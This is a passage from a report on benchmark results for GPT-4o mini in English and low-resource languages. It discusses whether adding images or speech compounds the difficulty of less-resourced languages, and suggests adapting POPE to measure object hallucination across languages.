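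The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy in English and its average in the 51 languages of the lowest-resource group. Guessing would score 25%.

| Task | English, words only | English, with pictures | Low-resource, words only | Low-resource, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a sentence for one topic | 88.5% | 68.3% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| Choose a topic for five sentences | 99.1% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 77.2% |

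Schmidt and colleagues conclude that models' handling of images declines faster than their handling of text as languages become less well resourced. The second task supports this, because pictures lowered scores by 10 points in English and 15 in the low-resource languages. But in the first task, they lowered scores by 20 points in English and 17 in the low-resource languages, which is about a third of the models' advantage over guessing in both groups. The second task may also be too easy to measure the effect of language properly, since GPT-4o mini was almost perfect in English without pictures.

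The evidence that the two difficulties make each other worse is therefore stronger for speech than for images, but it varies between models and languages. It also concerns accuracy, not hallucination, and CCFQA doesn't report abstentions separately from wrong answers.

POPE could be adapted to measure hallucination directly. Researchers could ask the same questions in English and Spanish, using either the photograph or a written description that lists its objects. The share of absent objects that the model said were present would be the hallucination rate in each of the four conditions.
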